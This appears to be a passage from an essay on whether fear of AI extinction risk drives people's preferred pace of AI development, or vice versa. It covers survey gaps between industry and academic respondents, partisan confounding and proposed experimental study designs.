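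But people's preferences about the speed of AI development could also shape their beliefs about the risk. An engineer who loves building AI, or owns shares in an AI company, has a motive to reject the arguments that AI could cause extinction, while an illustrator who has lost work to AI has a motive to accept them. This can happen without dishonesty, because people commonly examine arguments harder when they dislike the conclusion.

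Field's industry respondents fit this explanation only in part. They were keener than academics to build AGI as fast as possible and slightly more inclined to say that people overstate catastrophic risks (average agreement of 3.57 out of 5, against 3.27). But they disagreed more firmly that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29), and they were a little less confident that we can always turn AI off (2.71 against 2.93). Self-interest would push these last two answers the other way. With only 18 people from industry, though, any of these differences could be due to chance.

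A third possibility is that something else, such as politics, employer or social circle, shapes both people's fear and the pace they prefer. The AP-NORC poll offers some support for this. According to Fortune, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, although most people in both parties thought it important to keep AI under human control. Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, and President Trump had rejected pacing only weeks before. Voters who agree about control can therefore still disagree about speed because they have different priorities or trust different politicians.

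Party could create a false link between fearing extinction and thinking AI is moving too fast. Suppose that 60 of 100 Democrats and 40 of 100 Republicans fear extinction, and that within each party this fear has no effect on opinions about speed. If 75% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans say AI is moving too fast, roughly as in the poll, then 65 of the 100 people who fear extinction would say so (45 Democrats and 20 Republicans), compared with 60 of the 100 who don't. The five-point gap would look like an effect of fear even though party produced all of it. A much larger gap in real data would need a further explanation.

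Age is similarly hard to interpret. People under 30 were more concerned about the pace than people over 60. This would make sense if people saw AI as a gamble with their own lives, because the young have more years to lose. But young people also have most of their careers ahead of them, and they differ from older people in their politics and how they use AI.

The 1,171 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* all worked at companies that would have to slow down if governments used the tools the signers asked for, so employers clearly don't dictate opinions. Employers could still have a weaker influence. People who join such a company may come to see its products as less dangerous, and the most worried may leave or never apply.

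### A study that could separate the explanations

A better survey would ask each respondent how likely they think extinction is by a stated date, how much they think a year's delay would reduce that probability, and how fast they want AI to develop. The question about pace would have two versions, one in which every developer slows down and one in which only the respondent's country does. A random half of respondents would answer the pace question first, because being asked for a probability of extinction might make people more cautious.

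A survey of this kind would still measure only correlations. To test causes, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, by giving randomly chosen groups different material to read and then asking everyone about both risk and pace. The three explanations predict different results:

| What people read | If fear shapes preferred pace | If preferred pace shapes fear | If group loyalty shapes both |
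|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence about how dangerous AI is | Both change | Little changes | Little changes |
| News about jobs or medical cures, with nothing on danger | Only preferred pace changes | Both change | Little changes |
| Word that leaders of their own party or profession back a certain pace, with no reasons given | Little changes | Little changes | Both change |

The second row is the most useful. If a story about cures for cancer made people want faster AI and also lowered their estimates of extinction, the lower estimates could hardly be a response to new information about the danger. Another group could read evidence about how much safety research a delay would allow. If people's preferred pace depends on what a delay would achieve, this group should change its preferred pace but not its estimate of the present risk.

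Real results would be less clear-cut than the table, because the explanations can all be partly true. A frightening text might also remind people of other things they dislike about AI, so the study should measure worries about jobs and concentrated power too. It would also need a comparison group that read something neutral. A before-and-after survey of the audience at a public event, for example, has no such group, so it can't show how much of a change comes from the arguments and how much from the occasion.

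It would also need far more people than Field had. A study needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, a small but meaningful effect. Four groups would require 1,600 people, fewer than the 2,778 who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Paying each person $50, as AI Impacts did, would cost $80,000. Asking the same people again six months later would show whether the effects last.

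Researchers could test whether working at a frontier company makes people less afraid by following people who are about to change jobs. If it does, the estimates of those who join should fall compared with those of people who turn down similar offers. The comparison would be imperfect because researchers can't randomly assign people to employers. Those who decline may differ in other ways, and some may decline out of fear.

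Finke has proposed, as a simpler first step, surveying AI experts in the United States and China about what the risks are and which ways to address them look most promising. He expects contradictory answers with no clear majority, but thinks they might reveal unexpected agreement across borders. Adding a question about pace would show whether American and Chinese experts who see the same risk also want AI to develop at the same speed.
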